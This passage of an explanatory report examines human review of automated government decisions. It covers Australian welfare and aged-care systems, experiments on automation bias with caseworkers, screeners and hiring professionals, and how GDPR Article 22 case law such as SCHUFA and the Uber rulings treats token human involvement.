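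The department's April 2026 plan would restore the judgment by placing human decision-makers in Services Australia, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Several powers are to stay paused until the new arrangement is ready. Both agencies also have to change their computer systems and share more information about each person, and the department has to update the formal authorisations and write guidance and training. It also plans to monitor whether different officials decide similar cases consistently.

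That covers much of what a reviewer needs. But if the new decision-makers get four minutes a case, as many Polish counsellors did, they will sign off on decisions without exercising much judgment. They will also depend on records from the job agencies, and the Ombudsman's second report found that these agencies give Services Australia too little information for its investigations. People already make the agencies' own decisions, and the same report found that a high proportion of those are not upheld on review.

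### Aged care and disability support: assessments staff reportedly can't change

Critics accused the Australian government of removing people from some decisions while one of its departments was planning to restore their role in others. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, writes in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that a computer program now calculates older people's support packages. Staff assess each person and enter the information but can't override the result. Chaney says the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) wants to introduce a similar system.

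She describes the same limit on review. A reviewer in the department or at the Administrative Review Tribunal can order a new assessment, but the program then recalculates the package. This could work well if the first assessor entered something incorrectly. But if the formula undervalues some kind of need, a second assessment with the same answers will produce the same package, even if the tribunal sees the problem.

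A government might defend such a limit as fair, because two people with the same needs should get the same support regardless of an assessor's sympathy or a local budget. Chaney accepts that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, but she wants a law that lets an accountable person override the result in complex, high-impact decisions. Assessors who can't override it may be tempted to adjust their answers until the program produces a package they consider right, much as a Polish counsellor could, and that would undo some of the consistency.

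In August 2026 Parliament passed an NDIS bill that *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) describes as giving decision-making powers to a computer program and removing the right of appeal. The article, written for an outlet strongly critical of the government, also mentions denials about automation. The government had earlier consulted the public on rules for automated decisions, but according to Chaney, whose article argues for her own proposal, it had not followed up with a legal framework more than a year later. The published rules and the software should show whether staff can depart from the calculated package, but so far the claim that they can't rests on critics' accounts.

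### What stood between the official and a different decision

| System | What officials could do | What stood in the way | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Change the category | Written justification, monitoring, very short interviews | 0.58% changed |
| VioGén | Raise the risk level | Reportedly workload and unclear instructions | 5% changed, in a 2014 study |
| MiDAS, cases with staff | Investigate before a fraud finding | Averaged wages accepted as proof, missing information | 44% of findings later reversed |
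| Home Office IPIC | Reject the recommendation | Reasons required only for rejecting; alleged pressure from targets | No rejection rate given by either side |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Exercise discretion, in law | A computer process that didn't ensure it | Cancellations found unlawful |
| Aged care assessments | Enter the information | Reportedly no power to override, even on review | Disputed |

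Some of these obstacles make disagreement burdensome, and their effects add up. Ten minutes of writing is a nuisance for a counsellor with 20 clients and nearly impossible for one with 234. Targets discourage disagreement further, even when they have nothing to do with overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how Polish job centres with better results received extra money, which they could pass on to staff as bonuses. Staff responded by giving programme places to the most promising people. Someone the tool had wrongly put in the lowest category was a poor prospect on paper, so a counsellor had little to gain from spending time correcting the mistake.

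An agency can make it easier for officials to overrule the system fairly quickly, by cutting caseloads or requiring the same paperwork whichever way they decide. If officials then change many more results, the workload and paperwork were part of the reason they rarely did so before.

None of that helps where officials lack the authority to depart from the result or the software has no place for their decision. If Chaney is right, an aged care assessor who spends an afternoon with a client and writes excellent notes will still have to send her the package the program calculates. In such cases the agency first has to change the rules and rebuild the software, which for the Targeted Compliance Framework is due to take until mid-2027.

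## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Override rates from real offices rarely show how many mistakes officials caught, so researchers test this in experiments. They show people a computer's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often people correct the errors. The most useful experiments also include a group that gets no advice, because people make mistakes without a computer too.

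### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the work of a benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for SNAP, the US programme formerly called food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance so that 53 to 100 percent were correct, depending on the participant.

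Caseworkers answered an average of 49 percent of the questions correctly alone and 70 percent with a chatbot's suggestions. Even the least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 points. The results were different for the 35 questions on which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
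| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Caseworkers corrected fewer than one in five wrong suggestions, but automation bias can't explain all the misses. The control group got 62 percent of these questions wrong without a chatbot, so caseworkers would probably have made about three quarters of the mistakes anyway. The results on easy questions are more worrying, because most caseworkers got them wrong after a bad suggestion even though most could answer them alone. There were only four easy questions, so the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight.

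An agency could easily overlook this harm because a chatbot that is usually right can still improve caseworkers' overall results. Suppose caseworkers answer 100 questions like these with a chatbot that is right 85 times. At the rates in the table, they would get about 65 right, compared with 38 on their own. But on the 15 questions the chatbot gets wrong, the number they answer correctly would fall from about six to about three.

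The caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following its suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions, scoring only 65 percent on hard questions even when their chatbot was always right.

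These caseworkers advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes but don't decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official who applies one programme's rules every day should know them better. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept these people in the main results because caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention at work, which seems fair.

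### Automation bias or selective adherence?

Automation bias means trusting computers too much, while selective adherence means following their advice when it fits a stereotype. Selective adherence is harder to detect from overall figures, because a reviewer may catch most of the errors that affect one group and let through those that affect another.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for both in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

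The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how long such alertness lasts, or whether officials stay as alert under a full caseload.

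The absence of automation bias here is consistent with the chatbot results because the studies tested different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer to a computer more than to a human expert, while Gosciak and colleagues tested whether people do worse with wrong advice than with none. Someone who believes every confident adviser, human or machine, would show no extra deference to the computer but would still do worse when given wrong advice.

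### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals were paid more if they picked applicants who had done well.

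One group chose without advice from a system. A second group had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" system that used both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

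The discriminatory advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals slightly favoured women when working alone, showed no such preference with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias over nationality. So reviewers who disagree with a system nearly half the time can still pass on its bias if their disagreements have little to do with where it is unfair. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

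The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. But they also found that participants' stated preferences influenced their choices no more with a system than without one. The payments make the results harder to interpret, because most participants would have earned more by following either system. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and officials with savings targets might feel the same way.

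### Call screeners who corrected scores

The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives reports of child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Call screeners use the score, the caller's account and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. For some time, the tool wrongly read certain records as zero, so it showed screeners scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

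The screeners were good at noticing danger the score had missed. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of cases where the true score was higher, and in around 30 percent of the others. If they had only followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to worry.

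The screeners did less well when the score was too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which screeners could drop only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label. Of the reports that should not have had it, they investigated 57 percent and dropped 43 percent, which is a high share compared with the chatbot experiment. At lower scores, they showed no such clear tendency to correct overestimates. These findings are more relevant to benefits fraud than those for scores that were too low, because a household that an agency wrongly flags for fraud also has a score that is too high.

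A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the model would have given without the fault, though that score could also be mistaken about the family. The screeners may not have realised that anything was broken. They may have listened to the caller and made up their own minds, which is a good way to catch an error.

The study looked back at past decisions, so it could not show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills later measured this in *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in another US county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also look at a risk score, and did in at least 73 percent of decisions.

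In Grimon and Mills's trial, children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams' notes suggest that they used the score as a prompt to look at other information, such as how a family's circumstances had changed. They didn't simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to model this because the county could not let an algorithm make the decisions. The trial shows that officials can use a score well, but it doesn't measure how many wrong scores they catch, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

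### Why the results differ

The screeners could check the score against the records, so if the tool counted a family's past contacts with the agency as zero, they could look up those contacts. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had only the question and their memory. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could not tell from the files that a biased recommendation was wrong.

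Experience probably helped the screeners as well, because they had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. In an experiment on medical diagnosis from tissue samples, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants who reported more professional experience relied less on the AI, though they may also have ignored more good advice. Years of experience made little difference in the chatbot test, perhaps because knowing a dozen programmes fairly well doesn't prepare anyone for an obscure rule in one of them.

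Workload matters too. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure increased the AI's influence on people's final judgments. Psychologists call this influence anchoring, which means that people start from a number they have seen and don't move far enough from it. Reviews of the research, such as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), also point to tiredness, screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

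People also need to find out when the machine was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. Nobody in the chatbot experiment learned which suggestions were bad, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they lacked feedback on the AI's performance and their own. Case handlers in a benefits office get patchy feedback. A refused claimant may appeal months later to a different official, and the case handler who signed the refusal may never hear about it.

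### More disagreement or better judgment

A reviewer's override rate can rise because she has become better at spotting errors or because she has become more willing to reject results in general. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong results and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Her manager then tells her to be more sceptical, and she rejects 50 wrong results and 202 correct ones. She now catches 50 percent of the errors instead of 30 percent, and her override rate has roughly doubled, but she is no better at telling correct results from wrong ones.

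Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, makes this precise by converting each rate to a position on a standard bell curve and subtracting one from the other. Before the warning, 30 percent and 10 percent correspond to −0.52 and −1.28, a difference of 0.76. Afterwards, 50 percent and 22.4 percent correspond to 0 and −0.76, again a difference of 0.76. This difference measures her ability to tell right results from wrong ones, so only her threshold for rejecting a result changed.

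*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this method to compare an AI that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh the possibilities without recommending any. Recommendations shifted people's decision thresholds but did not make them better at telling cases apart. Ordinary performance figures did not show the shift.

How often judges overrule a risk tool doesn't show how well they catch its mistakes. A policy brief from ZEW (2023) reports that judges often overrule these tools in ways that harm defendants. It cites research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that following the tool's recommendations would have cut incarceration considerably without making the public less safe. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

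A more sceptical reviewer may still be worth having. If a wrong refusal leaves someone without rent money and an unnecessary check takes the office an hour, catching 20 more wrong refusals could justify the extra work. But replacing a correct result with a wrong one also harms someone.

### Which remedies work

Explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, according to the research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. For example, in the case of the woman whose late wages all counted as March income, an explanation that her March income exceeded the limit would be accurate but wouldn't help the case handler find the mistake. An explanation that showed her shift dates beside the payment would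 let the handler spot it in seconds.

People who understand a system's flaw don't necessarily correct it. ZEW describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Another popular idea is to quote the relevant policy beside each of a chatbot's answers. Gosciak and colleagues note that these citations can increase people's trust in the chatbot, and are still testing whether they make caseworkers more accurate.

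They also found little evidence in earlier research that warnings work, and cautioned that a warning can make people distrust correct suggestions too. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. No group used the generic system without being told this, so the study did not cleanly test the effect of a warning, but the result offers little support for the AI Act's approach of making reviewers aware of automation bias.

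The evidence on training is more hopeful but less direct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point less prone to automation bias than the general public, and attributes this to their training in decision-making and AI. But people who get into West Point differ from the public in many other ways, so a benefits agency shouldn't expect the same result from a half-day course.

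Asking people to commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer is the remedy with the strongest experimental support. *AI Watchdog* reports that this and similar ways of interrupting automatic acceptance reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But in a test with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, three such interventions failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first also takes longer, because the official has to do the assessment the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

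Direct tests of a second reviewer are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from the child protection teams, where the score improved fairness between groups more when the teams were larger. The county didn't assign workers to teams at random, so something else about the larger teams may explain this. Five people discussing a family from the start is also different from a colleague countersigning a finished file. In Allegheny County, a second person became involved only when a screener wanted to drop a report labelled mandatory, which made it harder to disagree with the tool. Requiring a second opinion before the office accepts a harmful result would instead add work to agreeing with the tool.

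### From the laboratory to a benefits office

The percentages in these experiments won't carry over to a benefits office. A case handler can phone an employer, which no participant in the chatbot test could do, and may know the local rules far better. But participants had no backlog, no manager counting their files and no reason to fear overruling the system. They also saw many more errors than most officials would. If a system is wrong in 2 of every 100 cases, a case handler may check files all morning without finding an error, which gives them some reason to stop checking.

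Staff may not use a tool at work the way they do in a test. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles alongside a randomised trial, and reports that use tended to decline during the pilot. An optional chatbot can't mislead staff who have stopped opening it, but a result shown at the top of every file is harder to ignore.

A wrong answer from a machine can make capable people do worse than they would alone, and this finding should apply to government officials too. An agency therefore can't assume that officials who were good at assessing claims before automation will be equally good at checking a computer's assessments.

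The comparison with unaided officials also shows when automation bias isn't the problem. A case handler who has only the payroll total for March would probably refuse the woman's claim even without seeing the computer's result, so hiding the result, warning him about it or asking for his judgment first would make no difference.

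## GDPR Article 22: when a human's part takes a decision outside the rule

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The restriction applies if the computer refuses the woman's benefit by itself, but not if a case handler counts as having taken part. His signature may therefore take the decision outside Article 22, even if he saw only the payroll total for March and so couldn't correct her claim.

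*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to automated decisions about individuals in general. The GDPR kept it and added explicit references to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

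### The tests in order

Article 22 covers the woman's refusal only if it is a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. If Article 22 applies, the agency must rely on one of the three exceptions (contract, consent or authorisation by law) and provide her with safeguards.

An outright refusal easily passes the effects test, but lesser measures are harder to classify. The GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, issued guidelines in 2017. The factors they list include whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts,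 and whether it excludes people or discriminates against them. Under these guidelines, suspending the woman's benefit for six weeks would surely count, while a letter asking her for one payslip probably wouldn't.

The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not anyone objects, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, could also be read as letting an agency automate until somebody objects. The difference is large for people on benefits, because many of them don't know that a computer made the decision and so wouldn't know to object.

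### What a signature is worth

Suppose two agencies use the same system to refuse claims. The first automates the decision entirely. It needs a law that authorises this and provides safeguards, and it must tell claimants about the automation and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The second has a clerk click "confirm" on 600 results in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 seconds.

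If those clicks count as human involvement, the second agency escapes every duty that depends on Article 22. Its claimants keep their other GDPR rights and can still appeal in the ordinary way, but the clerk's 48-second review gives them less protection than they lose.

Regulators have tried to remove this incentive by not counting token review as human involvement. Under the Working Party's guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. The European Data Protection Board endorsed the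 guidelines on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

"Actual influence" is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply to someone who can change a result and almost never does. Poland's job counsellors, for example, changed 0.58 percent of categories, and the guidelines set no threshold for deciding whether that counts as actual influence.

The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention is more practical. It covers the people who assess results, the technology and its design, the working process, and the organisation's governance. An agency therefore can't satisfy it just by pointing to a job description that lets the clerk overrule the system, because the clerk's screen, training and workload matter too.

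The guidance's most demanding point for a benefits office is the duty to consider factors the algorithm didn't use. A case handler who is allowed to look only at the payroll total can't do that, however much time he spends on the case. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but the authority that wrote it also enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands, so Dutch agencies have good reason to follow it.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether human review at Uber took its decisions outside Article 22. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that the software only raised an alert, that a specialist team then investigated, and that an account was deactivated only if two employees agreed. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and held that Article 22 didn't apply.

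The appeal court reversed that ruling. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and it had not given the drivers a proper hearing before it cut them off. On the evidence it had, the court considered the employees' part little more than symbolic, and so treated the deactivations as solely automated. (Rijo also links a later €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.)

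Uber had to show that its employees had investigated every alert thoroughly, and it didn't. They may have done so, and the ruling doesn't establish that they were careless. This precedent helps claimants, who can't see how a company reviews its decisions and could never prove that a reviewer did nothing. It also suggests that having a second person sign off adds little unless the organisation can explain what that person checked.

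### Finding the decision in a chain of steps

Most public systems have several stages, some automated and some not, but Article 22 refers to "a decision" as if there were only one. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale doubt that courts and regulators can find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent for many realistic systems.

A process can involve plenty of human judgment overall but none for some of the people in it. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims. Its system refuses 100 of them for missing documents and passes the other 900 to officials, who examine them carefully. The agency can truthfully report that people handle 90 percent of its claims, even though nobody opened the files for the 100 claims the system refused.

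An early automated step can also rule out results that a later reviewer would have chosen. If a system removes 200 of 250 applicants for a training course and an official freely picks 20 from the remaining 50, the official has no influence over the 200 rejections. Looking only at the last step would suggest that the process was under human control.

Binns and Veale also ask whether the effects test concerns what a step could do to people or what it did to a particular person. The same fraud flag may cost one claimant six weeks' money and another nothing. If only actual harm counts, the agency can't know beforehand whether Article 22 applies to its system. If possible harm counts, the article covers many people the flag never harmed. The second reading seems better suited to a rule that organisations must follow when designing a system.

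The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

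The court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The term "decision" is broad, and the German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. On SCHUFA's reading, only the lender made the decision. That would also have left a gap, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. A score therefore falls under Article 22 if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

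This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the last step. The lender may well have employed loan officers, but that didn't help SCHUFA if they nearly always followed the score.

The judgment doesn't quantify "strongly", and officials can agree with a score without relying on it. If they refuse 970 of 1,000 low-scoring claims, they may be following the score, or the claims may be bad. An agency could test this by hiding the score from some officials. If those officials refused only 600 of 1,000 similar claims, the score would account for roughly 370 of the 970 refusals, and it would be hard to deny that officials who saw the score drew strongly on it.

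Austria's highest administrative court soon applied this reasoning to a public body. The Austrian employment service (AMS) wanted to introduce a system nationwide in 2021 to estimate unemployed people's chances of finding work. People with at least a 66 percent chance of working 90 days in the next seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of working 180 days in the next two years went into the bottom group, and everyone else went into the middle group. The AMS meant to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training, on the middle group. Being a woman, being over 50 and having a health impairment each lowered a person's estimated chances. Counsellors could move someone to a different group.

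The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. That December the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, reasoning that counsellors had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned this judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It held that computing the chances can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if counsellors' decisions draw strongly on the result, even when counsellors formally have the final say. The lower court had not established how much counsellors relied on the computation.

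The Austrian ruling extends SCHUFA beyond contracts and beyond scores that one organisation sells to another, because the AMS both calculated the chances and used them. It also makes the legal question depend on what counsellors actually do with the number on their screens. The AMS gave its counsellors instructions and training, but these are evidence only of what counsellors should do. A figure like Poland's 0.58 percent would be much better evidence, but Poland has that figure only because its ministry kept count.

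### When a law authorises automation

Benefits agencies normally rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law, because they have no contract with claimants, and a claimant's consent would mean little if refusing meant losing the money for rent. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion among the purposes of such laws.

Article 22 is oddly weak on decisions that a law authorises. It requires "suitable measures" for them but doesn't list any, while it spells out safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. On a literal reading, a bank's customer could have a stronger right to human intervention than a person on unemployment benefit.

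The SCHUFA judgment largely closes that gap. According to the Court of Justice, an authorising law must at least give people the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must also use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low, correct the errors it finds and prevent discrimination. The case was about credit scores, but the court's reasoning concerns the exception itself and should apply to benefits as well.

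National laws use the exception differently. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR generally permits automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, but not if they are based on profiling. A Dutch agency can therefore let a computer work out a housing allowance from someone's rent and income, but it needs a more specific law to let a computer make decisions from a risk score.

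Germany's social code allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would miss. In the March example, if the woman writes that her payment covers three months of shifts, the authority must take that into account even if the software has no field for it. But she has to know that this information matters, and the letter she received may not have told her.

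Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. These decisions require either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest, along with safeguards. Decisions about disability benefits almost always need health data, so a government that wants to automate them needs a law that meets this stricter standard.

A law that authorises automated decisions doesn't make the software's rule correct. Parliament can authorise a computer to decide claims and provide a right to human intervention, and the agency can still count late wages in the wrong month.

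### What an explanation has to contain

To contest an automated decision, a claimant needs to know how the agency reached it. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions under Article 22, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

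The court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't use either. It may be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

That sort of explanation could help the woman on unemployment benefit more than another hour of the case handler's time. The agency could tell her that the system counted the whole payment as March income, and that she would have been under the limit if it had spread the wages over January, February and March. She would see the mistake immediately, since she knows when she worked.

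An organisation can no longer refuse such requests solely by claiming that the information is a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The GDPR guarantees information about a system's logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, which covers only "solely" automated ones. If an agency persuades a court that its clerk's 48 seconds counted as meaningful involvement, it can also argue that it doesn't owe claimants this information. The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, which doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated.

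### Robodebt, the childcare model and SyRI under Article 22

Applying these tests to the three scandals is partly hypothetical, because EU law never governed Robodebt and the childcare risk model had been running for five years when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. The comparison still shows which parts of each scheme Article 22 could have covered.

| Test | Robodebt's online phase | Childcare risk score | SyRI risk report |
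|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the debt | Arguably, selecting the file | Arguably, the report |
| Is it solely automated? | Yes | The selection was; the ruling on the benefit wasn't | Depends on the analysts' check |
| Is the effect significant? | Yes, a legal debt | For some applicants | Yes, the court held |
| Does a law authorise it? | A general power to use computers | The general Dutch exception excludes profiling | Specific legislation, with disputed safeguards |

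Robodebt's online phase is the easiest case to place under Article 22, because no official took a meaningful part in raising the debts. Australian social security law contained a general power to let computer programs make decisions. But Article 22 would also have required the law to include safeguards, and a review officer who receives no explanation of the debt is a poor safeguard.

It is less clear whether Article 22 would have covered the phases with more staff. An officer who had to use the average whenever payslips were missing had no actual influence over those debts, so the decisions might still have been solely automated under the Working Party's test. A government lawyer would reply that the officer could accept other evidence and sometimes did. The GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate would have been a more direct objection, because the department was recording fortnightly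 earnings that people had never had.

For the childcare model, the decision to stop a parent's benefit is the weaker candidate for Article 22, though the more obvious one. Officials made it without seeing the risk score, so it's difficult to argue that they drew strongly on the score. They knew at most that the file had come from a high-risk queue.

The selection itself is a better candidate for Article 22, because no official chose among the highest-scoring files. It delayed a new applicant's first payment, which is surely significant for someone who has to pay a nursery. The mother in the earlier example was waiting only for an increase, so the selection affected her less. Binns and Veale describe this difficulty. Judging the selection by what it could do to applicants would bring both the new applicant and the mother under Article 22.

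Both would then have been entitled to an explanation of the principles the model applied, and that explanation should have mentioned nationality. Toeslagen might still have struggled to meet the Court of Justice's standard, because the ministry couldn't say how much any one indicator had added to a score.

SyRI is the closest case of the three, and The Hague District Court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision. Under SCHUFA, decided almost four years later, a court would look at how strongly the receiving agencies relied on the reports. In Capelle the reports led to no investigations, so the agencies there hardly relied on them. But the Hague court had found that a report affected people even if nothing followed, so what the agencies did later matters less.

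Analysts removed explainable matches before the ministry issued a report. If their check was meaningful, the reports weren't solely automated. But the government kept the analysts' method secret, and under the approach in the Uber case that would count against the government, because the organisation has to show what its reviewers did. The authorising legislation might not have exempted SyRI from the rule either, since the court found its safeguards insufficient under the European Convention on Human Rights.

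### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU data laws. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposed text would allow such decisions "only where" one of those three grounds applies. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract ground even if a person could have made the decision.

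The Commission presents this as a clarification that gives organisations more legal certainty. The necessity test causes them trouble because a person could often make the same decision. For example, a bank employee can always assess a loan application by hand, so a strict reader could conclude that automating the assessment is never necessary for the contract. The proposal would rule out that reading.

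Critics see the proposal as a change of principle. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argues that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and says the proposal would weaken it.

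The critics are right that companies could automate more contract decisions than they safely can now. The claim about the general ban is less convincing, because "only where" still prohibits automated decisions outside the three grounds. But replacing a personal right with a rule for organisations could make the provision look less like something an individual can invoke. UK law has gone much further. Since February 2026, Rijo reports, it has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

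The proposal would change little for benefits agencies, since it still allows solely automated decisions that a law authorises. It also keeps the word "solely" and doesn't define meaningful involvement, so the agency with the clerk would have the same incentive as it has now.

The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (document 14756/26) on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main changes to the GDPR, which concern pseudonymised data, biometric verification and AI training, but does not mention automated decisions.

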